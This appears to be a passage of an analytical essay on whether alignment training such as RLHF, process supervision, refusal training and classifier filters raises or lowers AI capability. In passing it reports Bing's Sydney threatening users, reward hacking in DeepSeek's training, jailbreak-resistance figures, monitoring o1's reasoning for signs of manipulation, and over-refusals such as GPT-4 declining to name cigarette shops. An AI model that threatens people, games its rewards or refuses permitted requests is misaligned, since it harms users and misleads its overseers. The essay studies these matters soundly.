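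InstructGPT behaved as one would expect from its training instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT and GPT-3 the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 1. With no further instruction, the largest version of each model scored 0.23. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.20 and GPT-3's did not change. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", GPT-3 scored 0.29 and InstructGPT 0.40. The medium-sized InstructGPT scored 0.51, about twice as high as GPT-3 at that size.

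OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that models that follow instructions better might also be easier to misuse. This experiment shows that RLHF makes a model follow instructions, which is most of what customers wanted but only part of what people mean by safety.

### What else changed before ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, ten months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT. The table compares ChatGPT with the company's earlier models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered to developers in 2022.

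| Model | Underlying model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Trained as a chat assistant | Free to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | No | No | No | No |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing only the top and bottom rows cannot show which column accounts for the difference. The rows in between suggest that RLHF was not sufficient by itself, since OpenAI had already made it work in InstructGPT, which drew little public attention. They cannot show whether RLHF was necessary, because ChatGPT combined it with all the other changes.

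For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Heaven interviewed four of the chatbot's developers. The article calls RLHF the chatbot's "secret sauce", but the developers gave several explanations for ChatGPT's sudden popularity and were not sure of any of them. Leike said, "we don't understand. We don't know."

They did agree that ChatGPT was not much more capable than what OpenAI already had. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on ChatGPT, said that it scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, but said that OpenAI had made the system "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". His examples were that it talks in dialogue, is easy to reach through a chat page and tries to be helpful.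 RLHF contributed to the helpfulness, but the chat page was a product design choice.

Liam Fedus, another of the developers, said that OpenAI had added some conversational data and tuned the training process a bit, and that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman later explained why in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The earlier task, roughly to complete a text in a helpful way, confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. The chat task was clearer because everyone has an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. As a result, the labellers produced better data, and the model became more consistent and better at recognising its own limits.

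The underlying model had also improved. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, and Schulman's team soon found it good enough at programming to be a real help. OpenAI (2022) also made ChatGPT free during what it called a research preview, whereas its earlier models had reached the public mainly through other companies' software. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that he thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. It may also have made up few enough facts to be tolerable, and people then showed one another how to use it. Before the release, 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried it, and they basically liked it, but "no one really raved about it".

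These are recollections by people who built the product, some given after it became famous, and none of those people ran an experiment that removed one ingredient at a time. The testers' lukewarm reaction is still informative, because they had the model, the dialogue training and the RLHF, but not millions of other people using it at the same time.

### Would good dialogues have been enough?

Christiano argued in his 2023 post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success, because RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

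As the table shows, that was not right. Christiano answered similarly that models had become significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought the move from supervised fine-tuning in text-davinci-002 to RLHF in text-davinci-003 had made a real but modest difference. In his view, it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and had made it easy to try, when few people realised how good language models already were. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues.

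Habryka doubted that supervised training could have made ChatGPT useful. Good dialogues take a lot of work to write, and he thought imitation gave developers much less control over details, such as keeping a chatbot from saying something outrageous, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also noted that no capability-focused laboratory except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system by then, and he discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the older chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

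In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and seemed to create a natural experiment on the value of RLHF. Some users got the chatbot to call itself Sydney, its internal name, and it argued with people, threatened some of them and told a journalist that it loved him. Habryka relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the best available method short of RLHF. If so, he argued, using RLHF instead of supervised training made the difference between a viable product and one that wasn't. Somebody else in the discussion added that average scores on tame questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people are trying to provoke it.

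Sydney is weaker evidence than it looks. The claim about its training was a guess, and Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways. For example, it searched the web, and some users planted text online for it to find. It also ran on what OpenAI described as one of its next-generation models, which Microsoft had customised for search. Schulman's account to Patel also counts against Habryka's reading. Schulman said OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used everything the company had developed for instruction-following, then its main reinforcement-learning project. They occasionally gave amazing answers but "would sometimes give you pretty unhinged outputs". He said the chat models were more sensible. If the early GPT-4 versions had been through RLHF, as his account suggests, RLHF did not by itself prevent Sydney-like behaviour.

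Two academic papers from later in 2023 are more useful for Christiano's side. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. In a blind comparison, people judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Adding 30 dialogues to the training examples raised the share of excellent answers in conversation from 45% to 76%, which agrees with what the OpenAI developers said about conversational data. The study's weakness is that the systems it compared were built on different base models, so it compares whole products rather than two ways of training the same model.

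*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Lin and colleagues, went further and did no training at all. They put a short instruction and three example answers in front of each question to a base model. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the base models' answers about as highly as those of versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, and sometimes higher. Lin and colleagues also compared tuned models with their base models word by word. At most positions the two would have picked the same word, and the differences were largely in style, such as opening phrases and warnings. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that the training brings out abilities the model already has.

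Most of the questions in both studies were ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues also tried 30 sensitive prompts, and their model responded safely to 80% of them. A company might accept a 20% failure rate in a research model but not in a product, so Habryka could still be right that RLHF matters more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones.

Imitation may also have a built-in limit because, as OpenAI explained, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not what the human demonstrator knows. Suppose a trainer writes an answer giving a minor poet's birthplace. If the model learned the fact from its original training data, it learns to answer such questions. Otherwise, it learns to name a town confidently even when it doesn't know the answer. Labelers who rank the model's own answers can prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident invention.

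Schulman's view falls between those of Christiano and Habryka. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He said one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, but with several rounds in which people edited the model's own output, "you could have gotten pretty close but it would have been non-trivial". Schulman's view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. RLHF was probably not decisive for answering ordinary questions well, but people did have to keep correcting the model's own answers, through RLHF or another method.

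For AE Studio's purposes, the dispute over reinforcement learning may not matter much, because OpenAI's alignment researchers also developed the supervised version. It matters more whether people with no interest in alignment were about to do the same thing. Researchers elsewhere had already built two large collections of language tasks with instructions, FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each, and the resulting models performed only about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models nearly 80% of the time. The alignment team's advantage may have been that it trained on real customer requests.

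### Converting the gain into computing power

Advocates would like to be able to compare RLHF with the usual way of improving a model, which is to train a bigger one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 50 on some test, and that fine-tuning raises this to 60. If a model without the fine-tuning would need an amount C′ to reach 60, then

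compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C′ is five times C, the fine-tuning is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, at least on that test.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, including those for InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and the largest model took more than 130 times as much as the one with 1.3 billion. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the largest supervised one, so the gain from RLHF over supervised fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 130-fold. The gain from supervised fine-tuning over GPT-3 with a good prompt was equivalent to a more than 30-fold increase. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute.

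That is a very large number for a step that Davidson and colleagues estimated used about 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute. They warned against taking it at face value, because RLHF trains a model to please labelers and the test measured how much it pleased labelers. On many standard tests they found no gain. By the same method, giving GPT-3 a good prompt was also worth a factor of more than 130, and the prompt took two researchers an hour each.

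They also warned that a figure can be high because extra compute does little for the score. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points to a score, a technique that adds 6 points is equivalent to 10 times the compute. If the tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same technique is equivalent to 1,000 times the compute, although it improves the model by the same amount. A larger GPT-3 was better at predicting text but still wasn't trained to answer questions, so labelers' ratings rose slowly with size, and any technique that made it answer was bound to get a very high figure.

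In one of their examples, they credited InstructGPT with a gain of more than 130 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, because the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that 28% of the largest GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 30% of the smallest InstructGPT's. But 31% of the smallest GPT-3's answers were true without any alignment training, so by the same reasoning it would also be credited with a gain of more than 130. The result is more meaningful for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers, 19% of the smallest GPT-3's and 28.5% of the smallest InstructGPT's.

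The compute-equivalent gain is still a helpful way to describe the result. Using human feedback to make a model follow instructions cost far less than making the model larger, and no affordable increase in size would have worked as well. But this doesn't mean that InstructGPT was as capable as a GPT-3 with 3,900 times the training compute.

### Did RLHF add trillions of dollars?

Advocates sometimes say that RLHF made AI trillions of dollars more valuable. The claim is not absurd, since investors value the largest AI and chip companies in the trillions. But like a claim about an alignment tax, it needs a baseline, which should be what AI would be worth if nobody had developed RLHF.

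Suppose that all the AI products that descend from ChatGPT are worth $10 trillion today, and that $1 now is worth as much as $1.10 a year from now. Both numbers are invented. The credit due to RLHF then depends on what would have happened without it:

| Without RLHF | Credit to RLHF |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever makes language models useful | $10 trillion |
| Other methods work, but the products are always worth 10% less | $1 trillion |
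| Other methods work just as well, a year later | $0.9 trillion |
| Other methods work just as well, a month later | $0.08 trillion |

The loss would reach $2 trillion, the least that "trillions" could mean, only if the products were permanently worth 20% less or the delay lasted about two years and four months. Christiano thought that someone was certain to develop RLHF eventually, and that if no one had, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Both this view and Schulman's "pretty close" suggest a smaller loss. Anyone who accepts Habryka's view that supervised training could not produce a viable chatbot could argue for a longer delay, but in early 2023 even Habryka estimated ChatGPT's total effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. That is about a two-hundredth of $2 trillion, though investment is not the same as value and the industry has grown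 a great deal since.

A calculation based on the cost of compute also falls short of trillions of dollars. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Multiplying this by 3,900 gives $195 billion, for an amount of compute that no company would have bought.

Much of today's value also depends on things that RLHF did not supply. Without a strong underlying model, labelers would only have been choosing between bad answers. The chips, the data centres and the free chat page were also necessary, or nearly so. If each of these is credited with all the value that would vanish without it, the credits add up to several times the value of the industry. Christiano made a version of this objection to Habryka, listing OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, the design these models use,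 as causes that would all need a share of the credit.

RLHF is only part of what developers now do after a model's initial training. When Patel mentioned that GPT-4's rating in head-to-head comparisons had risen by about 100 points since its release, enough to win 64% of the time against the original, Schulman said that most of the rise came from this later training. He credited more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use. Some of that is RLHF and some is the ordinary work of improving a product. Valuing RLHF's own contribution at hundreds of billions of dollars would be defensible on fairly generous assumptions, but valuing it in the trillions requires assuming that nobody else would have found a good substitute for years.

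## Does alignment training make models more or less capable?

InstructGPT became much more useful, while its scores rose on some standard tests and fell on others. Three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Anthropic published a similar experiment with a more encouraging result, which AE Studio quotes at length.

### Large models gained and small models lost

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to language models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They collected two sets of human comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with tasks such as editing a document or planning a decision, and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and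 chose the more harmful reply.

The researchers then compared each trained model with an ordinary language model of the same size. They used seven tests, covering school and university subjects, trivia, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. They ran the tests with and without solved examples in the prompt.

After RLHF, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on average when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same as before when it did. Smaller models got worse, and Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion parameters. They wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models seemed to be "an almost-categorical no".

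Solved examples show a base model what sort of answer the tester wants. If RLHF had taught the large models new facts or better reasoning, much of their gain on tests without examples should have remained when both models saw examples. It disappeared, which suggests that RLHF mostly taught the models what sort of answer to give, as the examples do. Bai and colleagues wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills or only focuses a model on some of what it could already do. They also wrote that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them, and that theirs was very far from that.

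Their programming experiment had a similar result. They gave the same RLHF training, which included almost no code, to models they had already fine-tuned on Python. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the larger models improved and the smaller ones got worse. But the improvement was modest, and the original 52-billion-parameter code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt began with a couple of code examples, so RLHF had a small alignment tax by that comparison. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code.

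Bai and colleagues explained the effect of size by citing earlier findings that larger models need fewer examples when developers fine-tune them, and forget less of what they already knew. On this account, a large model can learn good behaviour without losing other abilities, as a small one does. They added that aligned behaviour is "just another capability". That is a fair description of how models learn it, but it doesn't mean that improving alignment improves other capabilities, or the reverse.

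They also gave two reasons for caution. The human feedback came from conversations with models of 52 billion parameters, so it may have suited large models better than small ones. And the multiple-choice prompts listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a small model on feedback from conversations with a small model and see whether it still lost capability.

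Size can't be the only factor. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, far above Anthropic's dividing line, yet RLHF alone still lowered its score by a quarter on one reading test and by a third in translation. Bai and colleagues tested neither skill, so their models could have had similar losses that went unnoticed. Lin and colleagues (a different Lin from the one behind *The Unlocking Spell*) later looked for such losses and, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, but it still left a small loss.

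The survey overstates the opposite case by defining the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. A definition shouldn't presuppose that loss, and Anthropic's large models didn't show it on the tests the company used.

### The price of harmlessness

The comparison with a plain language model also obscures a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which replies people had judged less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which replies people had judged more helpful. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained purely to be helpful to models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Harmlessness training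 therefore made models less helpful in the crowdworkers' judgment, though a company would see this only by comparing its product with a helpful-only assistant.

In an early version, alignment training clearly made the models less helpful. Many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on how they had collected the data. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, the models learned what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. Refusing was easy to learn and scored very well. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

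The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest reward model became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness and the largest only 1.5% less. This is a reason to expect the loss in accuracy to shrink as models improve. Bai and colleagues still thought that the tension was real and that caution might reduce performance somewhat.

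### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

A year later, OpenAI gave the same set of exams to the base and RLHF versions of a much stronger model, GPT-4. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0% (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio says that alignment has made virtually all frontier models "more rather than less capable". It cites the same pair of models, saying that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. Few people who have tried a base model would dispute that it is less useful. But an average gain of 0.3 points is hardly evidence of greater capability. It fits better with the idea that RLHF makes existing ability easier to use.

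The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a possible reason why exam scores moved so little. According to the "shallow alignment hypothesis", some training after the base model stage changes how a model responds, and especially which requests it refuses, more readily than what it knows or how it reasons. The survey finds evidence for this in selected models, but warns that the evidence does not show that such training affects only style or always leaves reasoning intact.

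Averages on exams can also miss important changes. OpenAI found that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. But training after the base model stage made GPT-4 significantly less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every hundred answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. GPT-4's base model was close to this ideal on a test of academic subjects, but the released version was not.

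Poor calibration makes it harder to know which answers to check. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that scores a point lower on exams but reliably warns of its mistakes. Calibration also matters for safety, and GPT-4's training made it worse while improving another trait related to honesty.

RLHF also made GPT-4 too cautious in some cases. When asked where to buy cheap cigarettes, an early version replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI then used GPT-4 to classify the model's answers against written rules, and used the results to reward the model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. A later version still warned about smoking but suggested some shops. In Leike's terms, OpenAI reduced the performance tax by increasing the development tax.

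### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Two months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI claimed a clearer success with process supervision, in which a reward model is trained on people's judgments of each step in a solution to a mathematical problem. The alternative, outcome supervision, trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right. The alignment argument for process supervision is that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, which outcome supervision would then reward. Rewarding the steps should produce reasoning that people can follow and endorse.

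In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on MATH, a collection of difficult school mathematics problems. They used a version of GPT-4 without RLHF to write many solutions to each problem. Labelers supplied about 800,000 labels marking individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict these labels.

To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied together the probabilities that each step was correct:

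score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a solution has eight steps, and the reward model gives each one a 99% chance of being correct. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities, about 0.92. If just one step has a 20% chance instead, the score drops to about 0.19.

For each test problem the researchers took the solution with the highest score and checked its final answer. Choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions, the process-supervised model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It also did better on questions from recent exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. For these, each method chose from 100 solutions per question:

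| Exam | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All 234 questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The method in the last column needs no reward model, because it takes the answer that the most solutions reached. On all three AP exams it did better than outcome supervision but worse than process supervision, so outcome supervision looks like a rather weak baseline there.

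Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. Their comparison is more demanding than most in this debate because it tests process supervision against another way of training a reward model that a developer might choose, rather than against a base model. The two large reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran smaller experiments in which only the kind of supervision differed, and process supervision performed better in those too.

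An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision gave about the same accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues thought this was because the study used much less step-by-step feedback than they did. Their own results suggested that a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better when there is plenty of both.

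The negative tax counts accuracy but not the cost of the labels. A computer can check the final answers in MATH for almost nothing, but people had to judge the 800,000 steps. Lightman and colleagues expected this difference to shrink in fields where answers are hard to check, since a labeler would then have to look for the first mistake anyway. They also said that nobody knew how far their result would extend beyond mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), similarly qualifies the claim with "at least in the math domain".

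A more important limitation is that Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not use it to train the model that wrote those solutions, though they called that a natural next step. They argued that process supervision is safer because of what it rewards, but they did not measure safety in the experiment, only correct answers.

### DeepSeek rewards the answers instead

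In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In training a preliminary version, R1-Zero, the company rewarded only correct final answers, which a rule or a program checked, and the use of a required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

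DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, including those that judge steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, a model learns to get high scores without doing what the developers wanted. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the original R1 report's objections to step rewards. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge of steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers have to keep retraining it.

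OpenAI's labeling project had run into a mild version of the problem. In its first phase, labelers built solutions by choosing acceptable steps one at a time, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. A model rewarded for every acceptable step might learn to write this way.

The two results are compatible. A flawed reward model may choose badly among 1,860 finished solutions, but those solutions were not generated to score well on it. In R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in every step, for 10,400 steps. That is over five million answers, and after each batch the training made whatever had scored well more likely. With this kind of training, answers that exploit a flaw in a reward model can become dominant, even if the same flaw hardly matters when choosing among finished solutions.

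Researchers are still trying to make step rewards work. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to use them to penalise errors more precisely. But it also reported that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relied on final outcomes, and that scores for individual steps were often noisy. This weakens the claim that developers will have to adopt process supervision because it performs better, since most of those who publish their methods have done well without it.

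Rewarding only answers did make R1-Zero's reasoning harder to oversee, because it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. Its tests showed that this made the model perform slightly worse, but the company kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. This is a small but unusually clean example of a positive alignment tax, since DeepSeek compared training with the language reward to the same kind of training without it.

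DeepSeek used learned reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because the company found that more training on preferences could lead to reward hacking.

### What OpenAI said about o1

AE Studio's main evidence for process supervision was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released four months before R1. But OpenAI's public account, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits o1's abilities to "large-scale reinforcement learning" and does not mention rewards for individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) still described the details of how OpenAI built o1 as unknown.

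One passage in OpenAI's account is even in tension with the alignment case for process supervision. The company hoped to monitor o1's reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. It said this required not training "any policy compliance or user preferences" into the reasoning, because the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI could still have rewarded correct steps in mathematics under this rule, so o1 may have had some process supervision, but the model should not count as evidence for the method.

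AE Studio correctly cites a fourfold improvement in resisting jailbreaks. On one test, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. But these are different products, and OpenAI attributed the gain to teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. It called this evidence of "reasoning capability directly benefiting model robustness". On that account, capability helped safety, whereas a negative alignment tax requires alignment work to help capability.

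The result is still good news about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-preview was harder to misuse and also complied with more of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous (97.6%, up from 92.4%). Like the results from Anthropic's larger reward models, this suggests that a more capable model can more reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

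### Safety training on reasoning models

The most direct evidence that alignment training makes models less capable comes from teaching reasoning models to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers. Other researchers had built s1.1-32B from the ordinary assistant Qwen-32B. Huang, Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of training data, one with a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal and the other, SafeChain, with long reasoning about each question.

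The researchers measured capability by averaging the scores on AIME, MATH and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). They measured safety by asking 1,000 new harmful questions and having another model judge the answers.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
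| s1.1-32B, trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below what it was before the model was trained to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

The first two rows show that training for capability can also reduce safety. Training Qwen-32B to reason raised its score by 22.6 points and more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. Compared with the original Qwen-32B, the SafeChain model scores 15.6 points higher in reasoning and gives nearly twice as many harmful answers. Compared with s1.1-32B, the same model is less capable and safer.

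Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from Qwen-32B. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's model by only one point, but it also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The researchers concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. They trained the model for five passes over safety data that contained only harmful questions, with no mathematics or harmless requests to preserve its other skills. This was likely to do some damage, especially when every example in one of the datasets taught the model to stop thinking almost immediately. OpenAI had faced a similar problem with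 InstructGPT and removed most of the loss by mixing in old training data. DeepSeek kept rewarding correct reasoning while training R1 to be helpful and harmless.

The evidence from SafeChain is also disputed. Jiang and colleagues, who created the dataset, reported that training on it made models safer and improved their reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning scores fell on all three of their tests. One of them, AIME, has only 30 problems a year, so s1.1-32B's drop from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems, but the model also scored lower on the other two tests.

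### Attempts to shrink the loss

Since then, researchers have worked on making safety training do less damage. Huang and colleagues had suggested that the DeepSeek model may have lost so little capability because SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model and resembled what it would have written itself. If that is right, much of the damage comes from training a model to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning rather than from teaching it to refuse.

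*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several approaches. Some researchers draw their safety examples from an existing reasoning model and keep only the best ones. Others found that examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and capability. That finding is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses from Huang's short refusals, unless the quality of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Another method, RPSA, identifies the parameters critical for reasoning and freezes them during safety training.

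*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning for most of the safety training. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model according to checks that a computer can verify. It also defines the tax precisely. If R(θ) is a model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards, the change is

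Δ = R(θ) − R(θ₀)

The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. For s1.1-32B, the tax from SafeChain was 7.1 points. The definition has no term for a positive Δ, the result AE Studio hopes for. It also compares against the model just before safety training, so everything RLHF did earlier to make the model helpful counts as part of the baseline.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves alignment work to an earlier stage by adding synthetic text to the pretraining data, in order to give the model better tendencies before any fine-tuning. The effect on general capabilities appears to have been marginal, and the researchers were optimistic that minor changes could address it. They also noted that developers will consider how hard a technique is to implement as well as its effect on test scores. Their technique needs no new algorithm, which keeps this development tax low.

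These methods weaken the claim that a large loss is unavoidable, and *EvalSafetyGap* likewise concludes that researchers should measure safety and performance together instead of assuming a loss. But the methods are meant to reduce the loss to zero, which would be valuable, though it would not make safety training a way to improve reasoning.

### Filters around the model

Some safety work leaves the model itself unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate models check users' requests and the answers from Anthropic's Claude. The system was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get a model to give detailed help with things like chemical weapons. The checking models learned from synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

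In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%. In ordinary use, they led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of requests.

Those drawbacks are small for the average user, but they probably affect some users more than others. Anthropic designed these filters to block information about chemical weapons, so a chemist is more likely to trigger them than someone asking for help with a cover letter. In the toughest human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. But that prototype refused many more requests than the later system whose drawbacks Anthropic reported.

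In 2022 Leike guessed that even 10% extra computing for alignment might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He later co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers*, which calls an overhead of 23.7% viable. The two judgements can be reconciled if customers or the company itself care enough about the danger, or if the filters make it possible to release a model that would otherwise be too risky. In the second case, the overhead should be compared with not releasing Claude at all, rather than with releasing it unguarded.

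### Where the tax changes sign

The table sets out the main measurements since InstructGPT.

| Method | Comparison | Result | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on models of 13 and 52 billion parameters | Plain model of the same size, no examples in the prompt | Higher average score | Negative |
| The same | The same, with examples in the prompt | About the same score | About zero |
| RLHF on smaller models | Plain model of the same size | Lower average score | Positive |
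| RLHF on GPT-4 | GPT-4's base model | Exams up 0.3 points, calibration worse | About zero on exams, positive on calibration |
| Process supervision, for choosing among solutions | Outcome supervision | 9.1 points higher on new exams | Negative |
| Reward for reasoning in one language | The same training without it | Slightly worse performance | Slightly positive |
| Refusal training on reasoning models | The same model before refusal training | 1 to 31 points lower | Positive |
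| Alignment pretraining | Ordinary pretraining | Marginal effect on capability | Near zero |
| Constitutional classifiers | The same model without filters | 23.7% more computing, 0.38% more refusals | Positive |

Alignment training tends to raise a model's test scores when it helps the model do what the test asks, and to lower them when it teaches an already capable model to hold back. The baseline usually differs too. RLHF's gains are measured against a model that nobody had trained to answer questions, and they shrink or vanish once that model gets a good prompt. The losses from refusal training and filters are measured against an assistant that already works, which is the comparison relevant to a company's choice today.

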